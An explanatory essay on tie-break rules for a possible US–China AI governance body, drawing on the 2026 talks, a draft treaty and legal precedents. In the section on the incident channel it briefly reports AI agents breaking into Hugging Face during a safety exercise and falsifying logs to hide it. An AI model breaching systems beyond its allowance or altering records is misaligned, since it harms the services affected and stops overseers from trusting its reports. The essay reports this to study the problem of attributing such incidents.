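# How a US–China AI body with equal seats could settle disagreements

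## Why a US–China AI body would have no majority

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In 2026 their governments agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to open a line for warning each other of serious incidents. Some researchers want them to go much further and sign an agreement, run by a joint body, that limits how large an AI system anyone may train. Neither government is likely to accept fewer seats on that body than the other, so it would probably be an equal-seat body, in which each government has the same number of votes and nothing passes unless both agree.

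A majority is more than half of the votes, so in a body with two members a majority requires both of them, which is the same as unanimity. Adding seats does not help as long as the numbers stay equal. If each government sends five commissioners, a majority is six, so a proposal backed by only one government needs a vote from the other delegation. It will not get one if commissioners vote on their government's instructions.

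Each side's power to block decisions in a US–China body would work differently from a veto in the United Nations Security Council. The Security Council has fifteen members. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, and a vote against it by any of the five permanent members stops it. The veto is an exception to the nine-vote rule, which can work without it. On procedural matters, nine votes are enough, whoever objects. When a permanent member blocks a resolution, the tally still shows whether the other fourteen members all voted in favour. Under the UN Charter, a member that is party to a dispute must also abstain when the Council votes on how to settle that dispute peacefully.

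If the two members of a US–China AI body disagreed, neither would have a majority, and there would be no third member to persuade. If decisions did not require both to agree, one government could give orders to the other. If the accused member had to abstain, the accuser would judge its own complaint.

Deadlock also has consequences, because it leaves the existing situation in place. A tie protects a site's owner if inspectors need a vote to enter, and it protects those who fear a project if a company needs a vote to start it. A tie-break is a rule agreed in advance that decides the outcome when the two sides disagree, so that the result no longer depends on the existing situation.

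### The talks of 2026

Nothing the two governments have set up so far makes decisions. Their first official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to staffing, because generalist diplomats and National Security Council officials ran the channel without support from an institution that had both technical skill and authority over AI models. The one concrete result of that period came in Lima later in 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

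Talks revived when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments outlined the present arrangement when Xi visited Washington in September. The White House then published a fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", to meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the Chinese foreign ministry described much the same outcome but called it the "China-US AI Dialogue", even though the White House had said the leaders agreed to use "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

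Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American preparations, gave the fullest account of the AI dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he wanted the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. These aims involve only exchanging information. The dialogue has no task comparable to that of the joint "Board of Trade" Bessent described in the same speech, which is to determine mutual tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction.

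Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, beside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should go ahead without a person involved. The US broadcaster VOA noted that no written statement released after the talks contained this understanding, so it rests on Bessent's word. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reported that the Chinese foreign ministry wrote only that both countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, and did not mention specific limits for military systems. At the APEC summit, Trump said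 he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Reuters expected the two presidents to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

None of these accounts mentions a vote, a rule of procedure or a power to issue orders. One has to turn to a proposal for a description of a US–China body that would make decisions.

### A draft council of two

The most fully developed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation whose staff think AI far more capable than humans is likely to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains complete treaty language and a commentary on each article. It limits training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point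 operations (FLOP). The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller ones.

Two organs would run the agreement. A technical body under a Director-General would collect declarations, track chips and propose changes to the rules. An Executive Council would sit above it, with the United States and China as its only members at the start. Under Article III, all "proactive" Council decisions need consensus, and each member can also veto decisions of the technical body. The Council may later admit other countries, but the consensus rule would apply to them too, so each new member could also block proposals, and a majority still could not pass them.

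What a disagreement between Washington and Beijing would produce under this draft varies a good deal with the subject:

| Decision | Who must agree | Result if the US and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection of a suspected site | Both Council members | No inspection |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors from both countries, in writing | The run does not start |
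| Urgent change to a compute limit | The Director-General alone, for thirty days | The change lapses after thirty days |
| Appointment of a Director-General | Both Council members | The post stays empty |
| Forcible action against a suspected violator | No one beforehand; the Council reviews it afterwards | The action goes ahead and the review reaches no finding |

The second row shows that a tie need not favour the suspect. For medium-sized training runs, Scher and colleagues treat a lack of approval as a refusal, so a government that wants to train must persuade the other's inspectors. The thirty-day rule for urgent changes lets one official's decision stand for that period even if the two members disagree. This is the closest the draft comes to a tie-break, but it covers only compute limits, the permitted size of unmonitored chip clusters and the boundary of forbidden research, so it cannot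 settle an accusation of cheating.

To make such an accusation, the worried government notifies the other one, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation does not satisfy the accuser, it can ask the Council to adjudicate and can request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site at another party's request. The consensus rule of Article X applies here, so if the site is in the United States or China, the government under suspicion holds one of the two votes and can refuse. If it consents, it must open the site within 24 hours, but both the accused and the accuser must approve the inspection team. The technical body is supposed to keep lists of acceptable inspectors, which would help if the two governments had filled them beforehand.

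The procedure could move quickly against any third country, since Washington and Beijing could agree on an inspection over that country's objection. Only the Council's two members could block inspections of themselves, and they are the two countries whose compliance matters most.

Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, where a requested inspection goes ahead unless a large majority of the council votes to stop it. They reversed the voting rule, so that an inspection needs the council's approval. They also acknowledged that members of the convention may take disputes to the International Court of Justice, but under Article XI of their own draft, disputes go no further than the Council. The article does not provide for outside adjudication, in which a court, tribunal or person that a state does not control makes a decision binding on that state.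 Both the United States and China have rejected outside adjudication in important cases.

Article XI would let the Council, once it "determines there was a violation", demand extra monitoring, require a country to give up hardware or call for sanctions. On a plain reading of Article III, that determination also needs consensus, so the accused country would have to agree to it. One could argue that consensus is not required because a finding of guilt is not a "proactive" decision, a word missing from the draft's list of definitions, but the voting rules provide no other way to decide such a case.

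Deadlock is dangerous because Article XII permits a government with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project to take protective actions on its own, as a last resort. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues chose deadlines of hours and days, hoping governments would wait for a ruling before acting, but they concede that no agreement can hold back a state that believes its security is at stake. A council of two may never reach a ruling. A government that waited the full term would then know no more than it did at the start, and might conclude that force was its only remaining option under the text.

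### Whether a treaty is near

Few analysts expect Washington and Beijing to sign anything like this soon. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. According to VOA, his reason is that the United States leads the AI race but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty on AI was "very, very unlikely" any time soon. He added that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks at all.

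Consistent with this view, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent. The Asia Society analysis identifies another obstacle, which is that in both countries the ability to test advanced models and the authority to act mostly belong to different officials. It forecasts a layered set of technical channels and narrow confidence-building measures that will take at least a year or two to emerge. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

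These seem to be sound arguments against a full treaty in the near term, but they are weaker reasons to put off thinking about ties, because the incident channel already raises questions that the two governments can answer in opposite ways. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager whom AFP consulted, asked whether the text defines an incident at all: "a stolen model? an AI-enabled intrusion? a market crash?" The experts whom VOA interviewed differed on what would count. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thought that an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger, once both governments had made their own companies report such events and had agreed on a threshold. Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on severe damage, whether physical or economic, and gave the example of a hospital forced to close by a cyberattack that an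 AI system carried out by accident. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks.

Sisson's distinction is hard to apply from outside. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how Beijing or Washington could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if something similar hit sensitive infrastructure. The governments would have to determine whose system was responsible from records that the system might have altered. They would also start with different suspicions. In his CNBC interview, Bessent spoke of dangerous Chinese models being used for cyberattacks, while the incident the experts kept returning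 to involved American models.

### Fact, interpretation and choice

These disagreements come in three kinds, which need different remedies. Questions of fact are about what happened, such as which system entered the network and on whose orders. Questions of interpretation are about what the agreed rule means, and the Shenzhen understanding raises many of them. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that the governments have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Centrum.cz asked whether a commander could approve an operation as a whole or would have to confirm every strike. Two governments could agree on everything that happened in a battle and still disagree about whether it broke the rule.

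A question of choice is about what the two sides should do next, such as whether to tighten a limit or extend it to a new technology. Evidence helps but cannot settle such a question, since the governments may want different things.

Real disputes mix the three kinds of question, and a government that is losing on one can move to another. An accused state might first deny the act, then say the rule never covered it, and finally propose changing the rule.

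### The data-centre dispute

The following case is invented. No such agreement, data centre or accusation exists, and either country could be on either side of it.

Two governments have agreed to ban any training run above 10^24 operations, and an equal-seat body supervises the ban. One of them has a data centre with 2,000 AI chips. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, the chip that Scher and colleagues use as their yardstick. Over thirty days, or 2,592,000 seconds, the chips run at 40 per cent of their full capacity. The total is

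2,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10^24 operations.

Both governments accept this figure. The accusing government says all of it went into training a single model, which would be about twice the limit. The operating government says a quarter of it did, about 0.5 × 10^24, and that the chips spent the rest of their time on inference (running finished models to answer users' requests).

This is a question of fact. The limit is about 48 per cent of the total, so investigators need only establish whether the share that went into training was above or below roughly half, and the two governments' claims lie far apart on either side of that line. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to chips to tell training from inference. Their draft would give both governments the same monitoring data but leave each to run its own verification effort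 and reach its own conclusion.

Now suppose both sides accept the investigation's finding that a quarter of the work was the model's initial training, a quarter was fine-tuning, and half was inference. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to particular tasks. The operating government says that "training" in the agreement means only the initial training, so its total is 0.5 × 10^24. The accusing government also counts fine-tuning and gets 1.04 × 10^24, just over the limit. The governments agree on which operations were run, but whether there was a violation depends on the definition of "training".

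Better drafting could have prevented that quarrel. Scher and colleagues define a training run to include fine-tuning, and they set a separate limit of 10^23 operations on training done after a model's initial training. Under their text, the fine-tuning in this example would break the rules by itself, at about five times that limit. But no drafter foresees every case, and new training methods will keep producing work that the definitions fit badly.

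Finally, the operating government proposes to raise the limit to 3 × 10^24, and the other refuses. One argument for raising it is that developers had already passed the existing limit by 2025. Scher and colleagues put the openly available models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B at about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations. But they also cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. On that trend, a fixed limit permits more capable models each year, which is a reason to lower it. An inspector could check both figures and still not know where to set the limit, because that depends on how much danger each government will accept for a given benefit.

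States have used at least five kinds of tie-break to get past such disagreements. A third-country technical umpire, an expert or laboratory from neither country, would answer a defined technical question for both governments, such as whether more than 48 per cent of the operations were training. In a joint fact-finding panel, experts named by both sides would examine the data centre's records together and report findings that would usually not be binding. If the governments split decision domains, each would have the final say on a fixed set of subjects or places, so one might rule on definitions and the other on inspections. A lottery would leave the decision, or the choice of who makes it, to chance. With a reversed default, the accusing government's request to inspect the data centre would take effect unless enough members agreed to stop it. In a body of two, the accuser itself would have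 to agree to stop it.

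## What Washington and Beijing have refused and accepted from outside judges

The two governments would find a third-country umpire harder to accept than the other four tie-breaks, because an outsider could rule against one of them. Both have refused such rulings when they thought their security was at stake. But their reasons differ, and each has accepted outside judges and inspectors more often than its speeches suggest.

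### The United States and the World Court

The International Court of Justice decides disputes between states that have consented to its authority. A state can consent to a single case, join a treaty with a clause that sends disputes to the Court, or accept the Court's "compulsory jurisdiction" by making a general declaration that lets any state with a similar declaration sue it. The United States made such a declaration in 1946 but excluded domestic matters "as determined by the United States of America", which let it decide for itself which cases the Court could hear.

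In April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States for mining its harbours and aiding rebels. Three days before the suit, according to the law journal article *Nicaragua v. United States in the International Court of Justice*, Washington had notified the United Nations that its consent would not cover disputes with Central American states. But the 1946 declaration giving that consent required six months' notice, and the Court held the change came too late. In November it found by eleven votes to five that it could hear the case. The American, British, West German, Italian and Japanese judges dissented.

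In a letter of 18 January 1985, the United States refused to take any further part in Nicaragua's case against it at the International Court of Justice, stating that the Court was "without jurisdiction" (ICJ press notice, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, 1985).

Robinson (1985), the State Department's Legal Adviser, gave the official reasons in a letter to a law journal. He called Nicaragua's claims "an inherently political problem that is not appropriate for judicial resolution". The United States regarded its policy in Central America as self-defence, and he argued that the UN Charter leaves questions of aggression and self-defence to the Security Council. Because the United States has a veto there, he was assigning the dispute to a body that could not rule against Washington.

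A December 1984 draft of the government's statement, kept among White House papers in the Reagan Library folder *Nicaragua's World Court Case/Nicaragua's ICJ Case*, goes further. The drafters wrote that much of the evidence against Nicaragua was sensitive intelligence, which they would not present "before a court that includes two judges from Warsaw Pact nations". They also complained that eleven of the sixteen judges came from countries that did not accept compulsory jurisdiction. An accusation about a secret AI project would raise the same two difficulties, since the proof might come from spying and the judges might come from countries friendly to the other side.

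On 7 October 1985 the United States gave notice that it would end its general consent to the World Court's jurisdiction on 7 April 1986. President Reagan said that continuing "would endanger our vital national interests", a reason that the newspaper editorial *Rocking the Rule of Law* quoted and attacked. Abraham Sofaer, Robinson's successor, called the 1946 declaration "an experiment that has not worked". According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rejects ‘Compulsory’ World Court Jurisdiction* (1985), he said that more than half of the UN's members had accepted compulsory jurisdiction by the time the United States did in 1946, so there was reason to believe that acceptance might become universal. Few countries joined later, and Britain was the only permanent member of the Security Council that still accepted the Court's general authority. The Court ruled against the United States in June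 1986, and Washington vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

The law professor Anthony D'Amato (1986) thought the withdrawal a mistake. In *The United States Should Accept, by a New Declaration*, he showed that the right to decide which cases were domestic had hurt the United States, which had invented it. Consent to the Court is reciprocal, so a state that the United States sued could claim the same right to avoid the case, as Bulgaria did when sued over an aircraft lost in 1955. Washington considered suing other states but gave up for fear that they would do the same. Under an AI agreement that let each government decide alone what its security exception covered, either could likewise block the other's complaints.

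D'Amato proposed that in cases about continuing hostilities the Court should declare what the law requires but issue no order. Sofaer had already answered him in a letter that "clever drafting" could not guarantee that judges would respect limits on their powers. D'Amato conceded that the Court had interpreted its own authority broadly, but he saw no evidence that it had ignored the clear meaning of words. Even if an umpire's mandate is narrow, a government that shares Sofaer's doubt will want some protection besides careful wording.

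### Security exceptions in trade law

The World Trade Organization (WTO) settles trade disputes through panels, usually of three experts. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the 1947 treaty that still governs trade in goods, lets a member break trade rules to take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain situations, including an "emergency in international relations". The United States holds that the government taking the action alone decides whether such a situation exists and whether the action is necessary. WTO panels have held that a government judges what is necessary, but that a panel may check whether an emergency exists.

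The two readings conflicted over President Trump's 2018 tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each brought a case. In December 2022 the panels found that the tariffs broke the rules and, as Supply Chain Dive reported, rejected the American security defence. NTD quoted the panels as "not persuaded" that the situation amounted to an emergency in international relations.

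Adam Hodge, spokesman for the Office of the US Trade Representative, replied the same day that the United States had held for more than seventy years that "issues of national security cannot be reviewed in WTO dispute settlement" (USTR, 2022). He said it would not "cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO panels" and that the tariffs would stay. The Biden administration was defending tariffs imposed by Trump, so the position does not depend on which party governs. Johnson, in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*, called the claim about seventy years "at best, a self-serving reinterpretation of history", since the United States had helped to write the 1947 text. That objection concerns Washington's past position and leaves little doubt about what it will do now. Twelve days after the steel rulings, USTR used the same terms to reject a panel report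 in favour of Hong Kong, in a case about origin marks on its goods.

China praised the steel ruling as "objective and just", according to Third World Network. The following August, a panel found that China's retaliation against the same tariffs was illegal. USTR (2023) was "pleased" with that report and accused China of hypocrisy for suing while it retaliated. Neither ruling took legal effect. The losing government appealed each one to the WTO's appeal body, which had been unable to work since 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of its judges.

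China has also used the WTO to challenge the American measures that matter most to AI. In December 2022 it filed a complaint about controls on exports of advanced chips, which Washington defends on security grounds. Beijing has therefore been willing to let outsiders judge American security measures, though that is much easier than letting them judge its own.

### Inspectors whom a president can turn away

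American law sets similar limits on inspectors. The statute Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the president to deny a request to inspect any American facility if he determines that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The convention gives members no such right in a challenge inspection.

The statute also lets the president object to an individual inspector whose presence "would pose a risk to the national security or economic well-being" of the country, and under the U.S. Code no court can review the objection. Plant owners get some protection from agreements the government negotiates on how inspections of particular sites will run. The Code also preserves their right to withhold consent, although the government can then ask a judge for a warrant.

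A 2006 U.S. law also restricts nuclear inspections. It forbids the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to take environmental samples over a wide area of the United States unless the president first makes a formal determination and reports it to Congress. Such samples can reveal work at undeclared sites, so the law restricts the method most likely to find something unexpected.

If both governments wrote a refusal clause like the 1998 one into their own laws, inspectors under an AI agreement could enter a data centre only if the government being inspected allowed it, whatever the agreement's terms.

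### China's defence of consent

Chinese governments have objected less to outside rulings on particular subjects than to judges they have not agreed to for the case at hand. In 1972, soon after the People's Republic took over China's seat in the United Nations, it rejected the general consent to the World Court that the previous government had given in 1946. It has since opted out of the clauses in several treaties that send disputes to the Court. When it joined the Genocide Convention in 1983, for instance, it declared that the clause on the Court did not bind it. Five years later, the United States entered a similar but milder reservation to the same clause, which requires its specific consent in each case.

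The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea forbids most reservations and lets one member take another to a tribunal whose rulings are binding, but members can exclude three categories of dispute. China excluded all three in a declaration of 25 August 2006, which the UN agency WIPO keeps on its treaty pages. According to a Chinese government summary printed in China Daily (2014), the exclusions cover disputes over maritime boundaries or historic bays and titles, disputes over military and law enforcement activities, and disputes before the Security Council.

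The Philippines nevertheless began an arbitration in January 2013 over China's claims in the South China Sea. Beijing returned the papers on 19 February, according to a text on the website of the National Institute for South China Sea Studies, and announced that it would neither accept the case nor take part in it. The Chinese government's *Position Paper* of December 2014 argued that the dispute was about sovereignty over islands, which the convention does not cover. Even if the convention did apply, it argued, the dispute was part of drawing a boundary between the two countries, which the 2006 declaration had excluded. It also argued that the Philippines had promised to negotiate. These arguments rested on the principle that every state is free to choose how it settles its disputes. Shortly before the ruling, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2016) added a political accusation, that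 the real aim of the case was to deny China its territory and maritime rights. In another paper, the ministry said that the Philippines had abandoned a commitment to consultation that China and its South-East Asian neighbours had signed in 2002.

China said far less about its military exclusion. The tribunal's award of July 2016 went against China on most points, but the arbitrators declined to rule on a stand-off between Chinese and Philippine vessels because they regarded it as military. They did rule on China's building of artificial islands, because Beijing had insisted that the purpose was mainly civilian. In its June 2016 text, the ministry said that defence installations on the islands had nothing to do with "militarization". A government that wanted a similar exclusion to cover a data centre might have to admit that the data centre was military, and it could be just as reluctant to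 do so.

Beijing declared the award null and void and also objected to the arbitrators. Each party may name one of the five, but China had named nobody, so the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea chose four of them. He was Japanese, and Chinese officials cited his nationality as a reason to distrust the result. The complaint closely resembles the American one about judges from Warsaw Pact countries. China was partly responsible for the problem because it had refused to take part, though it would say that naming an arbitrator would have meant accepting the case.

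China does support outside help that leaves the decision with the parties. In May 2025 more than thirty countries signed a convention in Hong Kong to found the International Organization for Mediation, which Beijing had promoted. A mediator talks to both sides and may suggest terms, but both must agree to start and to accept any settlement. Mediation would do little to break a tie in an equal-seat body, because a government that has refused a proposal in the council can refuse it again in front of a mediator. It could help when a government wants to give way but needs someone else to propose the concession.

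### Positions on the control of AI

The current US administration objects to international authority over AI at the rule-making stage, before disputes reach a judge. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 (Lexington Institute, *Kratsios On AI*) that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). He rejected them partly because he did not share the fear behind them, and he called existential risk an "ideological fixation" (CSIS, *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*).

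Kratsios (2026) argued in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that AI governance "must be local" because it has to serve particular people's needs, and that bureaucracies and centralised control would hold back adoption. Trump's own argument is about growth and rivalry. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" for AI and would watch the technology through its own Department of Justice (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). At the APEC summit in November he said of anything that would "control and stifle" the technology, "we won't allow that to happen, frankly". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reported his concern that international rules could hold the country back in its race with China.

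Most of these statements are aimed at the United Nations and other worldwide bodies, where the United States can lose a vote. It could not be outvoted in a body of two, and officials have left some room for narrower arrangements. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, saw possible benefits in working with partners on some national security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), but the talks he described were with allies. The U.S. government also told the UN committee on disarmament in 2025 that AI would increase confidence in arms control agreements, in the same statement that called control of AI through global bodies "counterproductive". A bilateral limit on training compute would still be a control on AI, and an umpire from a third country would bring back an outsider,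 which the administration has rejected for more than a year.

China is publicly friendlier to international rules. In the summer of 2026 Xi Jinping endorsed laws and regulations, technical monitoring, and early warning and emergency response systems, according to 24hod.sk's *Trump odmieta medzinárodné regulácie AI. Bojí sa, že ohrozia jeho superinteligenciu* (2026). In Shenzhen he asked Trump for closer communication and coordination on AI safety, Global Times (2026) reported. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a study from an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found that the two countries disagreed over the United Nations' role in setting and overseeing the rules. CSIS interprets China's support for the UN as a way to reduce the American lead and win influence abroad. That may be right, but a government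 that backs an international rule out of self-interest can still follow it.

China does not accept an outside judge in any of these statements. It can support rules made at the United Nations, where it has a veto in the Security Council and many friends in the General Assembly, and still refuse a tribunal that might apply those rules to it. It did so with the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which it ratified in 1996. The United States would probably resist early, over whether to have common rules at all, while China might agree to the rules and later resist proposals to enforce them.

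### What they have accepted

Both governments have obeyed binding rulings in ordinary trade cases. In 2003, WTO appeal judges ruled against an earlier set of American steel tariffs in cases brought by China and others, and President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs within weeks. His administration had defended them as temporary relief for an industry hurt by imports and had not claimed a security exception. In 2014, China lost a case over its limits on exports of rare earths, metals that electronics makers need. It had defended the limits as conservation, but dropped its export quotas in 2015.

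The United States also went to the World Court by choice while it was attacking the Court over Nicaragua. It had agreed with Canada to let a special chamber of five judges draw their sea boundary in the Gulf of Maine, and the December 1984 statement cited that case as a proper use of the Court. In 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Rebuffing World Court, U.S. Calls on Moscow to Accept Rulings*, the Reagan administration proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union accept the Court's decisions on a list of treaties, including some on technical subjects such as patents and others on diplomatic privileges. A State Department spokeswoman said at the same time that "issues involving the use of force and national security do not belong" there. The offer is the closest Cold War parallel to a technical umpire for Washington and Beijing, and it depended on keeping security off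 the list.

Washington did not always hold to that line. In 1992 Iran sued the United States over naval attacks on Iranian oil platforms, under a 1955 treaty that sent disputes to the Court. The United States disputed the Court's jurisdiction, lost that argument, and then defended the case through to judgment. In 2003 the Court found that the attacks were not necessary to protect essential security interests, but it rejected Iran's claim on other grounds. In 2018, after the Court ordered it to ease some sanctions on Iran, the United States announced that it was leaving the treaty.

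Inspections have gone more smoothly than court cases. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the chemical convention, monitored the destruction of the American stockpile until it was complete in July 2023. In China they check industrial plants and the destruction of chemical weapons that the Japanese army left behind in the Second World War. Both governments also let the IAEA inspect some civilian nuclear sites, from lists that each draws up itself. They have accepted outsiders in their own disputes too, including in a 1914 treaty on commissions of inquiry and in the 1993 search of the Chinese ship *Yinhe*. Both also helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which gave outside inspectors a large role there.

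The trade deal that Washington and Beijing signed in January 2020 has no adjudicator. Complaints go from officials to ministers, and if talks fail, the complaining side may decide on its own to suspend an obligation.

### A five-part test

Both governments' policy is to refuse outside adjudication on security matters, though there have been exceptions in practice. The cases they accepted differ from those they rejected in several ways, which helps explain the refusals.

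| Case | Did the result bind? | Who chose the outsiders? | Secrets at stake | Technical question? | Lawful way out | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Maine boundary | Yes | The Court, after consulting both governments | None | Largely | None once the case began | US accepted |
| Steel (2003) and rare earths (2014) | Yes | WTO members jointly | Few | Largely | Keep the measure and bear retaliation | US and China complied |
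| Routine chemical inspections | No, inspectors report findings | The OPCW, though states can reject individuals | Some, with negotiated limits on access | Yes | Leave the convention on 90 days' notice | Both accept |
| Nicaragua's suit | Yes | UN members, by election | Intelligence | No | Six months' notice, too late for this case | US refused |
| South China Sea arbitration | Yes | A Japanese judge named four of five | Few | In part | None once the case began | China refused |
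| Steel tariffs (2022) | Yes, unless appealed | WTO officials, if the parties disagreed | Few | No, panels had to judge an "emergency" | Appeal to a body with no judges | US refused |

Six cases are too few to show which of these features mattered most, and governments do not always give their real reasons. The table does show that great powers sometimes accept binding results, as they did on a boundary, on steel and on rare earths. It also suggests that how a government labels its own conduct matters a great deal, since the United States gave way on steel tariffs in 2003 but refused to in 2022, after it had begun to call such tariffs a security measure.

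Five questions follow for any tie-break that involves an outsider.

1. **Does the result bind?** A government can accept a report more easily than an order, because it keeps the power to decide what to do about it. The price is that a loser can ignore the report. In the data-centre dispute, an umpire might state what share of the operations went into training and leave the two governments to say whether that was a violation.

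2. **Who picks the outsider?** Both governments have attacked judges by nationality. An umpire whom both approved before any dispute arose would be harder to attack. If the choice waits until there is a quarrel, a government can block the procedure by rejecting every candidate.

3. **What secrets does the outsider see?** To measure training in the data centre, an umpire would need records of what the chips were doing. These could expose the design of a model, a company's customers or military work. The accuser has secrets too, if its suspicion came from spying.

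4. **Is the question technical?** Whether training took more than 48 per cent of the operations is something a laboratory could answer. Whether fine-tuning counts as training needs someone to read the agreement, which is nearer to what judges do. Whether the limit should rise to 3 × 10^24 is a choice between policies, and neither government has let an outsider make one of those on a security matter.

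5. **May a party lawfully walk away?** An exit makes it easier to sign, and it also gives a government that is losing a case a way to escape. The length of notice decides which effect is stronger. Washington tried to withdraw its consent three days before Nicaragua sued, and the six months it had promised in 1946 kept the case alive. An umpire who needed two months to examine a data centre could finish under a six-month rule, but a government that could leave at once might be gone before the answer came.

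## A US–China precedent for third-country inspection: the Yinhe, 1993

In the summer of 1993 China let a third country check an American accusation about its exports. The United States said that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for poison gas to Iran. Saudi officials searched the ship at the port of Dammam, with Chinese representatives and American experts present, and did not find the chemicals. No treaty laid down a procedure, so the governments improvised the terms while the ship waited at sea.

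### The accusation

The two chemicals were thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, which have industrial uses but can also be used to make mustard gas and nerve gas. In a 2001 interview excerpted in *Spy vs. Spy* (van Heijst, 2018), John Tkacik, the chief China analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau at the time of the case, described how it began. American officials thought their intelligence was very good, but if they warned Beijing while the ship was in a Chinese port, someone could remove the evidence. So they first asked the Chinese foreign ministry only whether Chinese law forbade selling the chemical abroad. An official replied the next day that it did. The Americans waited until the ship had left China before Ambassador Stapleton Roy raised it by name.

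Tkacik also recalled an earlier check by another third country, Singapore. Customs officers there asked for the ship's manifest and found the suspect container listed, bound for the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas. They could not look inside because the containers were too close together in the hold for anyone to open the doors. Tkacik was speaking from memory, and some of his dates are weeks later than those in the newspapers of 1993.

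American officials at first avoided publicity and asked China to turn the ship around, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. A quiet return would have kept any chemicals out of Iran without revealing whether the ship carried them. In early August China made the dispute public, denied the charge and accused the United States of "bullying". American planes and warships followed the ship. Gulf states would not let it dock, and it spent twenty-four days in international waters.

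### The terms of the search

China said the Yinhe was due to unload its Iranian cargo at Dubai and offered to have the cargo checked there. The Independent reported the offer along with President Jiang Zemin's assurance to American congressmen that the ship carried no banned ingredients. Meanwhile, American diplomats spent days asking several Gulf governments to receive the ship for an inspection. By 24 August China had agreed to a search in Saudi Arabia, which had friendly ties with both sides (Los Angeles Times, 1993). The choice of place therefore needed the consent of China, the United States and Saudi Arabia.

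Saudi Arabia was not clearly neutral. It had bought Chinese missiles in the 1980s, but it relied on American military protection and was a rival of Iran, so China took the greater risk in accepting it. But Washington could hardly dismiss a Saudi finding that cleared the ship, because the Saudis had little motive to help Iran get chemical weapons.

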